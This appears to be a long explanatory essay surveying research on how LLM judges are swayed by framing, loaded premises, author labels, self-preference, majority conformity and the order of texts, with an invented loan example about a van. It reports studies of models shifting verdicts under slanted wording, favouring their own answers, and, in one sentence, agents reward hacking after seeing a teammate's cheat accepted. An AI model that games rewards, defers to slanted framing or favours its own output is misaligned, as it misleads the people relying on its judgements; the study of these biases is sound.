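Adding a reference summary to the prompt alongside the original article can also make a judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the original article made its complaints about a news summary more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of this gain. The judge may have treated legitimate differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

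Leaving material out isn't always harmful. In the same study, a judge given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims under examination found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. But that selection didn't favour either side, and a short summary that keeps mainly the good news could be much more misleading.

### How wording alone changes a decision

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) created a test called FRAGILE from 24,070 two-option decisions, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between duties to work, family and friends. They recorded which option a model preferred, then told other models to rewrite the text in favour of the opposite option while preserving the facts.

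There were three kinds of framing:

- *Value-tinted narration* retells the scenario so that a value such as security or independence stands out.
- *Temporal slice* describes the model's preferred option in terms of its long-term consequences and the other option in terms of its immediate ones.
- *Narrative vividness* turns the other option into an action scene. For example, "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

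The flip rate was 28.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, 21.9% for Mistral 7B and 32.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 27.6%. The paper's abstract gives the Llama figure as the average.

Each pair of figures below gives the flip rate after framing and then, as a control, after a plain paraphrase.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
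| Temporal slice | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Averaged over the whole table, framing changed 28.3% of answers, only about ten percentage points more than the 18.2% changed by paraphrasing. Vividness did not increase the share of answers that changed. Across a wider set of six model families, value-tinted narration added 21.3 percentage points and temporal framing added 8.6.

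Flip rates may understate the effect of framing because they don't measure how much a model's probabilities change. The change was large in more than half of Llama's flips after value-tinted narration, compared with about a fifth of its flips after paraphrasing.

The rewrites didn't always preserve the facts. GPT-4.1 mini checked each rewrite but could pass one with one or two minor details added or removed. One rewrite that received full marks changed a plan to fund a community's "immediate needs" into one to fund its "enduring needs", which is arguably a different plan. In medical triage, describing a consequence as imminent is hard to distinguish from calling the patient an urgent case. Temporal framing changed between 55% and 79% of the three models' triage decisions, and some of those changes may have been reasonable.

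The rewrites also always pushed against the model's preference. The flip rates therefore measure how often deliberately slanted text can change these models' verdicts, and an ordinary summary would probably change them less often.

Hwang and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by changing the prompt. An instruction to be objective raised the flip rate to 50.7% for Llama, 52.3% for Mistral and 53.1% for Qwen. Asking Qwen to reason before answering raised it to 58.3%. The researchers conclude that these remedies amplify framing, but they note in an appendix that the remedies often changed the models' answers to the unframed text too. Two unrelated answers to a two-option question will differ about half the time if the options are equally common. Flip rates near 50% may therefore mean that the remedy itself changed the answers, so each remedy needs its own baseline.

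A general instruction to decide by stable values worked somewhat better, but only as a system prompt. It lowered the flip rate to 20.8% for Llama and 22.0% for Qwen, while Mistral's barely changed. The researchers' own method, which alters the model's internal activity, reduced flips in all three models. However, it also lowered Mistral's accuracy on the conflicts between duties by 18.8 points under value-tinted narration.

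Other experiments have found framing effects ranging from large to negligible. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models answered a voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings. They chose one of the options 4.3% of the time with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that an emotional narrative had a negligible effect on decisions that followed an explicit rule, even without an instruction to ignore the narrative.

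Much of this difference may depend on whether the model has a rule to apply. If a lender's rule is to refuse any business without insurance, a cheerful description of Nadia's van doesn't change the answer. The wording can affect the answer much more when the question is "Is this plan sound?", with no such rule to settle it.

Giving the model more facts doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. Before choosing, they could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards. The difference in choices between the two wordings was clearly within 10 percentage points in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. Two models still showed differences of 28 to 66 points. These results may not apply to reasoning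 models, which were largely insensitive to this kind of framing in work by Ge and colleagues that the paper cites.

### Leading questions and loaded premises

A question can be misleading even when the fact it states is true. "Given that there are no competitors nearby, is the van a sound business?" uses one favourable fact as its premise and also suggests an answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested the premise and the suggested answer separately with legal, financial and medical cases.

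In one legal case, a person wants to sue a chain whose local shop has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is a tempting wrong answer. A leading question names one of the categories ("Is this a consumer question?"). A loaded premise draws attention to a detail that points to one category, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the shop. The question that accompanies it can still be neutral. The prompt always included the whole case.

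The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice questions for nine open models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Version of the question | Pointed to the right answer | Pointed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leading question only | 79.9% | 43.8% |
| Loaded premise with a neutral question | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| Both | 82.1% | 47.3% |

Changing which answer the question named made a 36-point difference, while changing the direction of the premise made only a 6-point difference. Adding a misleading premise to a misleading question didn't lower accuracy further.

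With no premise and a neutral question, the models scored between 55% and 62%. Oddly, they scored higher than this when given misleading premises and a neutral question. The premises can't have been very misleading on their own, perhaps because the models could check them against the full case. A judging model that receives only the first chatbot's assessment can't do that, so a loaded premise might affect it more. The nine models answered without writing out any reasoning, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

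The models were also less consistent than their average accuracy suggested. Each case had dozens of yes-or-no versions, and no model answered every version of even one case correctly.

### AI-written passages against retrieved ones

When the prompt contains both Nadia's plan and the first chatbot's assessment, the second chatbot may have to choose between them. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested a similar conflict using factual questions. For each question, a model wrote a background passage, and a search system found a passage of similar length in Wikipedia. The researchers kept the questions for which only one of the two passages led the model to the right answer. They then gave the model both passages in random order.

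GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models answered correctly 71% to 95% of the time when only the AI-written passage led to the right answer, but 15% to 22% of the time when only the Wikipedia passage did. The models also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

The models' preference for AI-written passages had at least two causes that don't depend on authorship. Those passages were more similar to the question, and they were complete, while the search system's passages could begin or end mid-thought. The models favoured the AI-written passages even when these contradicted what they had learned in training, so agreement with that knowledge wasn't a major cause.

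We found no repeat of this experiment with current models, but later work helps explain the result. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), small judging models preferred an AI-written summary to one assembled from sentences of the original in at least 97% of comparisons. The paper attributes this to the better quality of the AI-written summaries. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for AI-written text but, unlike most of the models in the 2024 experiment, show no detectable extra preference for their own text.

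*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested how models handle conflicts between written summaries, numerical data and forecasts from outside tools. The models favoured recent evidence more consistently than evidence the prompt described as reliable. Outside forecasts sometimes had too much influence even when they conflicted with direct evidence. If these patterns hold in Nadia's case, the assessment's fourteen-month forecast could outweigh the figures in her plan, especially if the assessment is more recent.

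In systems that search for their own material, a similar preference can affect which facts reach the judging model. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that the search model Contriever strongly favoured human-written passages after training on a human-written collection, but favoured AI-written passages after training on an AI-written version of it.

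### Separating selection from wording

We found no study in which one model summarises a case, a second decides from the summary, and the researchers trace both facts and wording from the summary into the decision. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* used different models to write and read its passages, but its questions had short factual answers. An invented example shows how such an experiment could work.

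Suppose Nadia applies for a loan to buy the van. The lender's file contains five facts in her favour and five against. A source model writes an upbeat summary that keeps four of the favourable facts and one of the unfavourable ones. The lender's judging model then estimates the probability that she will repay. The experimenter repeats this many times with each of four versions and averages the estimates.

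| Version (invented figures) | Facts for / against | Wording | Estimated probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 5 / 5 | neutral | 50% |
| Summary | 4 / 1 | upbeat | 80% |
| Neutral summary | 4 / 1 | neutral | 72% |
| Balanced summary | 5 / 5 | upbeat | 56% |

The summary raises the estimate by 30 points. Cutting the ten facts to the selected five raises it by 22 points with neutral wording (from 50% to 72%) and by 24 points with upbeat wording (from 56% to 80%). Changing the wording from neutral to upbeat raises it by 6 points with all ten facts and by 8 points with the selected five.

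The two measurements differ because the upbeat tone has slightly more effect when most of the bad news is missing. Averaging them divides the whole shift without favouring either order. If $v_F$, $v_S$, $v_N$ and $v_B$ are the estimates from the file, the summary, the neutral summary and the balanced summary, then

$$\text{Selection}=\frac{(v_N-v_F)+(v_S-v_B)}{2}=\frac{22+24}{2}=23$$

$$\text{Wording}=\frac{(v_B-v_F)+(v_S-v_N)}{2}=\frac{6+8}{2}=7$$

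Selection accounts for 23 of the 30 points, or 77%, and wording for the other 23%.

The 23 points aren't necessarily an error by the judging model. Suppose each favourable fact doubles the odds of repayment, each unfavourable one halves them, and the odds start at 1 to 1. The ten facts in the file cancel out and leave a probability of 50%. The five in the summary give odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. A model that took the summary as complete could justify an estimate even higher than 72%. It should be more cautious if it has reason to think the source model left out unfavourable facts.

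The file is also longer than the summaries and has a different layout, which could affect the estimate. Testing a fifth version, a neutral summary of all ten facts, would measure this effect. If it gave 52%, 2 of the 30 points would come from condensing the file. Using 52% in place of 50% in the formulas would then give 22 points for selection and 6 for wording.

The main practical difficulty is writing the versions. The balanced summary needs the five missing facts added in the source model's upbeat style, and the neutral one needs the slant removed without losing any information. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should check both.

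### Counting the facts in the reasons

The judging model's stated reasons can show which facts carried over. This works best when the prompt contains both the file and the summary, because the model can then mention any of the ten facts. The experimenter numbers the facts, collects the reasons from many runs and marks which facts each set of reasons mentions. Repeating the count with only the file in the prompt gives the baseline.

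| Facts in the file (invented figures) | Mentioned, file alone | Mentioned, file and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Four favourable facts in the summary | 60% | 85% |
| One favourable fact left out | 60% | 40% |
| One unfavourable fact in the summary | 60% | 80% |
| Four unfavourable facts left out | 60% | 30% |

On average, adding the summary raises mentions of the facts it contains from 60% to 84% and lowers mentions of the facts it omits from 60% to 32%. If $m$ is the share of facts mentioned with the file alone and $m'$ is the share with both documents, the carry-over is the difference between these two changes:

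$$\text{Carry-over}=(m'_{\text{kept}}-m_{\text{kept}})-(m'_{\text{omitted}}-m_{\text{omitted}})=24-(-28)=52\text{ points}$$

Adding the summary also shifts the balance of the model's reasons. With the file alone, the model mentions an average of three favourable and three unfavourable facts in its reasons. With the summary added, it mentions 3.8 favourable and 2.0 unfavourable, although all the unfavourable facts are still in the prompt.

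A third model can mark which facts the reasons mention if it gets a separate question for each fact, such as "Do these reasons mention that the van is twelve years old?", and a person checks a sample of its answers. Searching for exact words would miss facts that the judging model has rephrased. To trace wording, the experimenter can search for distinctive phrases that appear in the summary but not in the file, such as "untapped market".

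The count treats all ten facts as equally important, which is rarely true. Models also grade importance differently. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of clinical details, agreement between the models was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written grading rules and a different pair of models, agreement was 0.66. An experimenter who wants to weight the facts should therefore write grading rules before collecting any verdicts.

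A model can also mention a fact without using it in the decision, or recognise that the evidence is mixed and still give a one-sided verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judging models 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The prompt offered "conflicting" as a verdict and included three examples of it, but the models still judged between 21.3% and 48.0% of the claims supported or refuted. When Xu asked two of the models in a fresh context whether the evidence had two sides, they recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had judged one-sidedly.

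To find out whether a fact affects the verdict, the experimenter has to remove it from both the file and the summary and rerun the prompt. If removing the fact that Nadia has no insurance doesn't change the repayment estimate, that fact had little influence, even if the model cites it in its reasons every time.

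## Testing whether the stated author matters

Nadia could paste the same assessment of her van under the heading "ChatGPT wrote this", under "My accountant wrote this", or with no heading. Comparing the model's verdicts tests the effect of the stated source, because only the heading changes.

Some author labels deserve more weight than others. If a chatbot follows advice labelled as an accountant's more than advice labelled as ChatGPT's, it may be responding to the accountant's expertise rather than to whether the author is human.

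### Experts, friends and other language models

Bajaj and Tiganj compared three labels in an experiment with yes-or-no questions. They took 300 questions from each of three existing sets. BoolQ questions are about a short passage, StrategyQA questions require several unstated reasoning steps, and ETHICS questions call for moral judgements. The judging models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1.

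One prompt included the sentence "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." Other prompts replaced the experts with friends or other language models, and the groups had one, three, five or nine members. The groups were always unanimous and never gave an argument.

The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine sources gave it. The second column is the range of error rates across the four models when the prompt contained no other answers.

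| Question set | Wrong with no answers shown | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The last two columns include errors the models would have made anyway. On ETHICS, the nine language models may have added anywhere from almost nothing to 25 percentage points to the error rate. The comparison between labels is more reliable because both columns include roughly the same baseline errors. Calling the sources experts instead of language models raised the error rate by 20 to 25 points on every question set. The error rates for friends and language models were within two points of each other.

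The expert label also made the models more likely to follow correct answers. Larger groups had more influence, but Bajaj and Tiganj conclude that the label mattered more than group size.

Llama 3.3 70B's probabilities show that it gave other language models more weight than friends, although this rarely changed its answer. On BoolQ, nine wrong experts shifted its log-odds by 7.97 towards their answer, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. By Bayes' rule, these shifts would be appropriate for groups that were right about 99.97%, 98% and 91% of the time.

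### When a person and a language model disagree

In their second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj gave each judging model one answer from a person and the opposite answer from a language model. Each question appeared twice, once with the person correct and once with the language model correct. The table shows how often the judging models changed their baseline answers and how often those changes were to the person's answer.

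| Question set | Changed, expert against language model | Of these, towards the expert | Changed, friend against language model | Of these, towards the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 7.1% | 91.2% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| StrategyQA | 7.1% | 94.7% | 4.0% | 37.9% |
| ETHICS | 12.7% | 81.3% | 9.5% | 27.9% |

The models usually sided with an expert over a language model, and with a language model over a friend, so they don't seem to have a general preference for people or for machines. Preferring a language model to a friend may be sensible, since a friend could be anybody and these questions suit language models well.

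The results for friends are also less certain than they look. Each percentage for BoolQ and StrategyQA is based on fewer than 100 changed answers. In the example prompt, the person's answer comes first and the language model's second, and the paper doesn't list order among the things it varied. Coming last may have helped the language model against the friend, but it can't explain why the expert won.

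If Nadia pastes in "ChatGPT says the plan is viable" alongside "my accountant says it isn't", these results suggest the second chatbot will favour the accountant's view. But the experiment tested short questions and answers given without reasoning, and a page of detailed reasoning from ChatGPT could influence the chatbot more than ChatGPT's name does.

### Identical texts attributed to different people

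In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale put labels on whole paragraphs. Each of four models wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, climate policy and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 1.

Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no stated author and nine times with different stated authors. These were "a person", people from China, France and the United States, an unnamed language model, and each of the four models by name. With no stated author, average agreement was generally above 90%.

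The table shows how two of the labels changed average agreement, in percentage points, compared with no label.

| Judging model | "A person from China", politics and international relations | "An LLM", all topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 | −0.53 |
| Grok 2 | −14.22 | −0.34 |
| Mistral | −4.51 (not statistically significant) | −0.85 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | −2.64 | +0.60 |

The largest average drop in agreement came from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, when it rated statements about international politics attributed to a Chinese person. Across all 24 topics, the same attribution lowered its agreement by only 6.18 points. Of the three international topics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points on the war in Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on the war in Gaza, so it must have fallen by about 51 on Taiwan's sovereignty to produce the group's average.

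DeepSeek's explanations suggest a reason. It gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The second score was apparently based on whether this author would hold that view rather than whether the statement was right. Grok 2 did something similar with a statement supporting universal healthcare, which fell from 95% to 0% when the author was changed to "a person from the USA".

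The drop from 95% to 15% that Kapetanovic and colleagues cite also concerns a single text, a pro-Ukrainian statement that DeepSeek itself had written. A label can distort one judgement this badly, but such cases are far from typical.

Telling the models that a language model had written the text had very little effect. When the University of Zurich announced the study, it reported that language models "trusted humans more than other LLMs" (University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*). This is true of most of the models tested, but the "LLM" label changed each model's average agreement by less than one percentage point. If Nadia's assessment would have scored 70 out of 100 with no label, an effect of that size would leave it between 69 and 71.

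### Putting a model's name on the text

Naming a specific model as the author could have a larger effect than naming "an LLM". *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested author labels on blog posts. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a post for each of ten titles. Each model then chose the best of the three posts for every title. The posts had no labels, true labels or one of two sets of false labels.

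The table shows how often each judge chose its own post. Some of the figures for ChatGPT come from adding the reported changes to its score without labels. A judge choosing at random would pick its own post a third of the time.

| Judge | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 54% as "ChatGPT", 18% as "Gemini" |

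Without labels, all three judges chose their own posts more often than chance, though some of those posts may have been better. Correct labels increased this tendency only in Claude. Gemini almost never chose its own posts when they were labelled "Gemini", but chose them about half the time when they were labelled "Claude". The judges seem to have responded to each name's reputation, which helped posts labelled "Claude" and hurt those labelled "Gemini".

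Saraf and colleagues say that with the first set of false labels, judges favoured the posts they believed to be their own, but their two main examples don't support this. Gemini favoured posts it had written itself, which were labelled "Claude", and Claude favoured posts it had written itself, which were labelled "ChatGPT".

The experiment used only 30 posts. The false labels also changed all three names at once, so a post could gain votes just because a rival had received a less popular name. When the judges rated coherence, informativeness and conciseness instead of choosing a winner, labels moved the ratings by at most 12 points out of 100. Choosing a winner can turn a small difference in quality ratings into a large difference in votes.

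Germani and Spitale's results are also evidence against a general preference among models for text labelled with their own name. Three of the four models they tested agreed slightly less with statements that were labelled as their own. The labels included a country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so the effect of the model's name can't be separated from the effect of nationality. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement by Grok 2 supporting Taiwan's independence was 50% with no label and 0% when the statement was labelled as DeepSeek's own.

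### Why hiding the name doesn't remove self-preference

Removing the author's name from a text removes the name's effect on a judging model, but the model can still prefer text like its own, even without identifying the author.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this preference with medical questions. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with names hidden and the answers in random order.

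The researchers compared where a model ranked its own answer with where the other seven judges ranked the same answer. If $r_{\text{own}}$ is the model's ranking and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the others' average, then

$$\text{Self-preference}=\bar r_{\text{others}}-r_{\text{own}}$$

A positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher. Since both rankings are of the same answer, a model doesn't get a high number just for writing well. The average was 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

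The table gives the figure for each judge. The average positions in the second and third columns are calculated from the paper's other results.

| Judging model | Position given by the other judges | Position given by the model itself | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
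| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

All eight models favoured their own answers, including the two Qwen models, whose answers usually ranked near the bottom. Claude Opus 5's self-preference looks moderate, but it could hardly have been higher because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average.

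On 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the rankings with every model's name showing. Average self-preference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore didn't reduce the bias, and may have increased it slightly.

Models probably prefer their own answers because they use similar standards when writing and judging. A model that tends to write long answers with headings and cautious advice may also rate such answers highly, and it may overlook the same omissions when judging as when writing. Ansari and colleagues suggest style, formatting and habits of reasoning as causes, but they didn't test them separately. The five scoring criteria in the prompt weren't the cause, because self-preference was still 1.26 places on a smaller sample without them.

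Self-preference in this sense means disagreeing with other judges, who may be wrong. The doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so it isn't known whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its answers or the other models underrated them. Results also differ on how common self-preference is, since *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing.

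Part of that disagreement may come from the choice of measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet it scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. This can happen when a judge marks strictly, giving its own answers low scores and the other answers even lower ones. Counting how often a model prefers its own answers can instead overstate its bias, because a model that writes the best answers should prefer them.

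### How the number of other voices matters

An assessment can also name several authors. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. People followed the group on about a third of these trials. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models.

In August 2026, the psychology news site PsyPost reported that AI agents adopt popular opinions without being told to (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). The report is based mainly on *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*), in which agents chose between two options with no information in favour of either. The study therefore shows that models can follow a majority, but not that they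 give up correct answers to do so.

PsyPost also covered two follow-up studies. In one of them, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They told each agent what the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. If $m$ runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to 1, when everyone supports the first, then the probability of choosing the first was close to

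$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the majority and $h$ is the model's own leaning. The same formula is simpler in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(m)}{1-P(m)}=2\beta(m+h)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, the model chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. When 90% of the group supports the second opinion, $m$ is −0.8 and the model chooses the first only 8% of the time. A group of such agents can stay with the second opinion for a long time, even though each agent leans towards the first.

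This happened in some of the simulations. With Gemma 3 27B, 50 agents usually settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but they settled on "biological sex classification" when enough of them started with that opinion. They always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels". In another simulation with the first pair, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion and then removed them. The remaining agents kept the new majority opinion.

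The other follow-up, *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), tested 12 open models on questions with right answers about simple images, such as which of two options matches a coloured square. It used only images that the tested model judged correctly with near certainty when alone, so baseline errors can't explain the results.

In most models, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising as the number of wrong participants grew towards ten, and in some it approached 100%. In a few larger models, it levelled off after three or four wrong participants, as it usually does in people. In detailed tests of Qwen2.5 32B, conformity fell sharply when just 20% of the participants gave the right answer, and almost disappeared when half did. Conformity was higher when the comparisons were harder.

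*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tests six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest". The researchers ran each prompt 100 times to see which words a model used by itself. They then asked it to choose between words after other participants had all picked the one it had used less often.

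| Word chosen by the other participants | Average rise in the model's use of it, with ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used itself | 49 points |
| An unused word, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| An unused word, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word, far in meaning | 0 points |

For words the model often used itself, one participant produced a rise of 22 points. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten changed the averages by less than three points. This levelling off makes sense if the participants' errors are correlated.

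The current models followed the group when its word was plausible and ignored it otherwise. Much of this conformity did no harm, because several words can properly fill such a blank. Models also differed a great deal in how far they moved. When ten participants chose another of the model's own common words, Claude Opus 5.5 moved by 33 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 73.

Other agents' work can change what a model does as well as what it says. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Vaid reports that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

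### Whether models defer specially to AI

Most of the evidence so far suggests that models don't trust AI more than people, since they conform to sources labelled as AI about as much as to comparable people, or less. The models Bajaj and Tiganj tested followed language models about as often as friends and much less often than experts. In Germani and Spitale's study, the "LLM" label hardly changed the ratings.

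Bellina and colleagues also changed the stated source in their image tests. Models followed sources labelled as scientists, judges or police officers more than unnamed participants, and followed those labelled as children or chatbots less. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned in training to treat people as more trustworthy than other machines.

The main evidence for special deference comes from *LLMs Trust Their Own* by Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026). They showed 12 open models a wrong answer shared by seven other participants and counted how often each model switched to it from its own answer. The questions covered line lengths, science and logic. In some versions, they also told the model which group it belonged to.

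| Who gave the wrong answer | Followed, same group as the model | Followed, other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants or people | 17.4% (AI) | 11.8% (people) |
| Same model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

With no groups mentioned, the models followed the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The "AI" label raised this rate by about 4 percentage points, and the human label made no clear difference.

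This small preference may have little to do with AI. Telling a model that it belonged to Group Blue raised its conformity to other members of Group Blue by almost as much, although the groups were arbitrary. The prompt in the AI version also described some participants as "AI assistants like you", which emphasizes their similarity to the model. Bellina and colleagues' chatbot label did not emphasize this similarity, which could explain why the two studies disagree.

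When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity in the condition with no groups fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the AI label no longer had a clear effect. Credentials mattered more than group membership. Without reasoning, the models followed wrong answers from participants described as "safety-aligned" 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% for participants described as lacking that credential.

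The evidence doesn't show that language models generally defer to AI more than to people. They respond more strongly to signs of expertise, and some respond slightly to signs that the source is like them. But most of these experiments used older or open models, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, who tested current ones, described the other parties only as "participants".

A better test would give a current model the same assessment, attributed either to "an AI system that has been right about 80% of similar plans" or to "a consultant who has been right about 80% of similar plans". Because the stated accuracy is the same, the model has no reason under Bayes' rule to treat the two versions differently. Any consistent gap between the verdicts would be due to the kind of author.

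## Testing order and conversation history

Nadia can change the second chatbot's verdict by moving the first chatbot's assessment, even if she keeps its wording the same. She might put the assessment before or after a consultant's report, or hold it back until the second chatbot has answered. The second chatbot may also have judged other people's plans earlier in the same conversation. These can all produce order effects, but they need different tests.

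### Swapping two texts

Suppose Nadia asks the second chatbot which is better, the assessment or the consultant's report. To test for *position bias*, a preference for a text because of its place in the prompt, she runs the question many times in each order. If the chatbot picks the assessment with probability $p_1$ when it comes first and $p_2$ when it comes second, then

$$\text{Preference}=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\qquad\text{Position effect}=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

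If the chatbot picks the assessment 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its preference for the assessment averages 55%, and position shifts that by 15 points in either direction. If Nadia had tested only one order, she would have seen either a clear win or a clear loss for the assessment.

| Invented example | Assessment chosen when first | Assessment chosen when second | Preference | Position effect |
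|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Judge B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Judge C | 52% | 48% | 50% | 2 points |

Judge B always picks whichever text comes first, so its 50% average contains no information about the texts. Judge C has the same average because it rates the texts about equally. An experimenter should therefore report the position effect as well as the average.

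Averaging the results from both orders removes position bias completely only if position shifts the choice by the same amount in each order. Suppose a judge would pick the assessment 95% of the time without position bias. Putting the assessment first can raise that rate by at most 5 points, to 100%, but putting it second can lower it by 15 points, to 80%. The average is then 90%, which understates the judge's preference.

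An experimenter who can run each order of two texts only once can accept a verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie. Some of those ties will come from random variation between runs. The number of possible orders grows quickly with more than two texts, so it is easier to shuffle the texts for each run, as Ansari and colleagues did with their eight medical answers.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran the swap on twelve judging models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 2,205 pairs of AI-written responses in seven languages. Human annotators had already picked the better response in each pair, or called a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judging models favoured the response that came first, and how much they favoured it varied by criterion and language.

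The annotators' choices show why testing only one order can be misleading. Excluding ties, they preferred the first response in 58% to 64% of comparisons on every criterion except safety. The better response may have happened to come first more often, or the annotators may have had a position bias too. Either way, a judge that always picked the first response would agree with them in more than half of those untied comparisons.

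Pairs that people consider equal are a cleaner test, because no difference in quality can explain why a judge picks the first response in both orders. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties, but only 13.8% of the overall quality comparisons.

Content placed first doesn't always have more influence. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-27B described earlier, a wrong note with no argument did more harm after the question and its options than before them, while a note with a false argument did more harm before them. The effect of position therefore has to be measured for each kind of prompt.

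### When the last answer is also the user's

A user might write, "My accountant says the plan won't work, but I think it will." If the chatbot agrees with the user, it may be favouring the user's opinion or just the last opinion in the sentence. A test that always puts the user's view last will count both as sycophancy.

*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) used bets to separate sycophancy from a preference for the option mentioned last. It used 100 factual questions, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. In one version, two of the user's friends had bet on the answer, and the model had to name the winner. The user had no stake in this bet, so favouring the friend mentioned last couldn't be sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Large favoured that friend by 6.95% and 3.11% relative to the expected result, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no significant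 preference.

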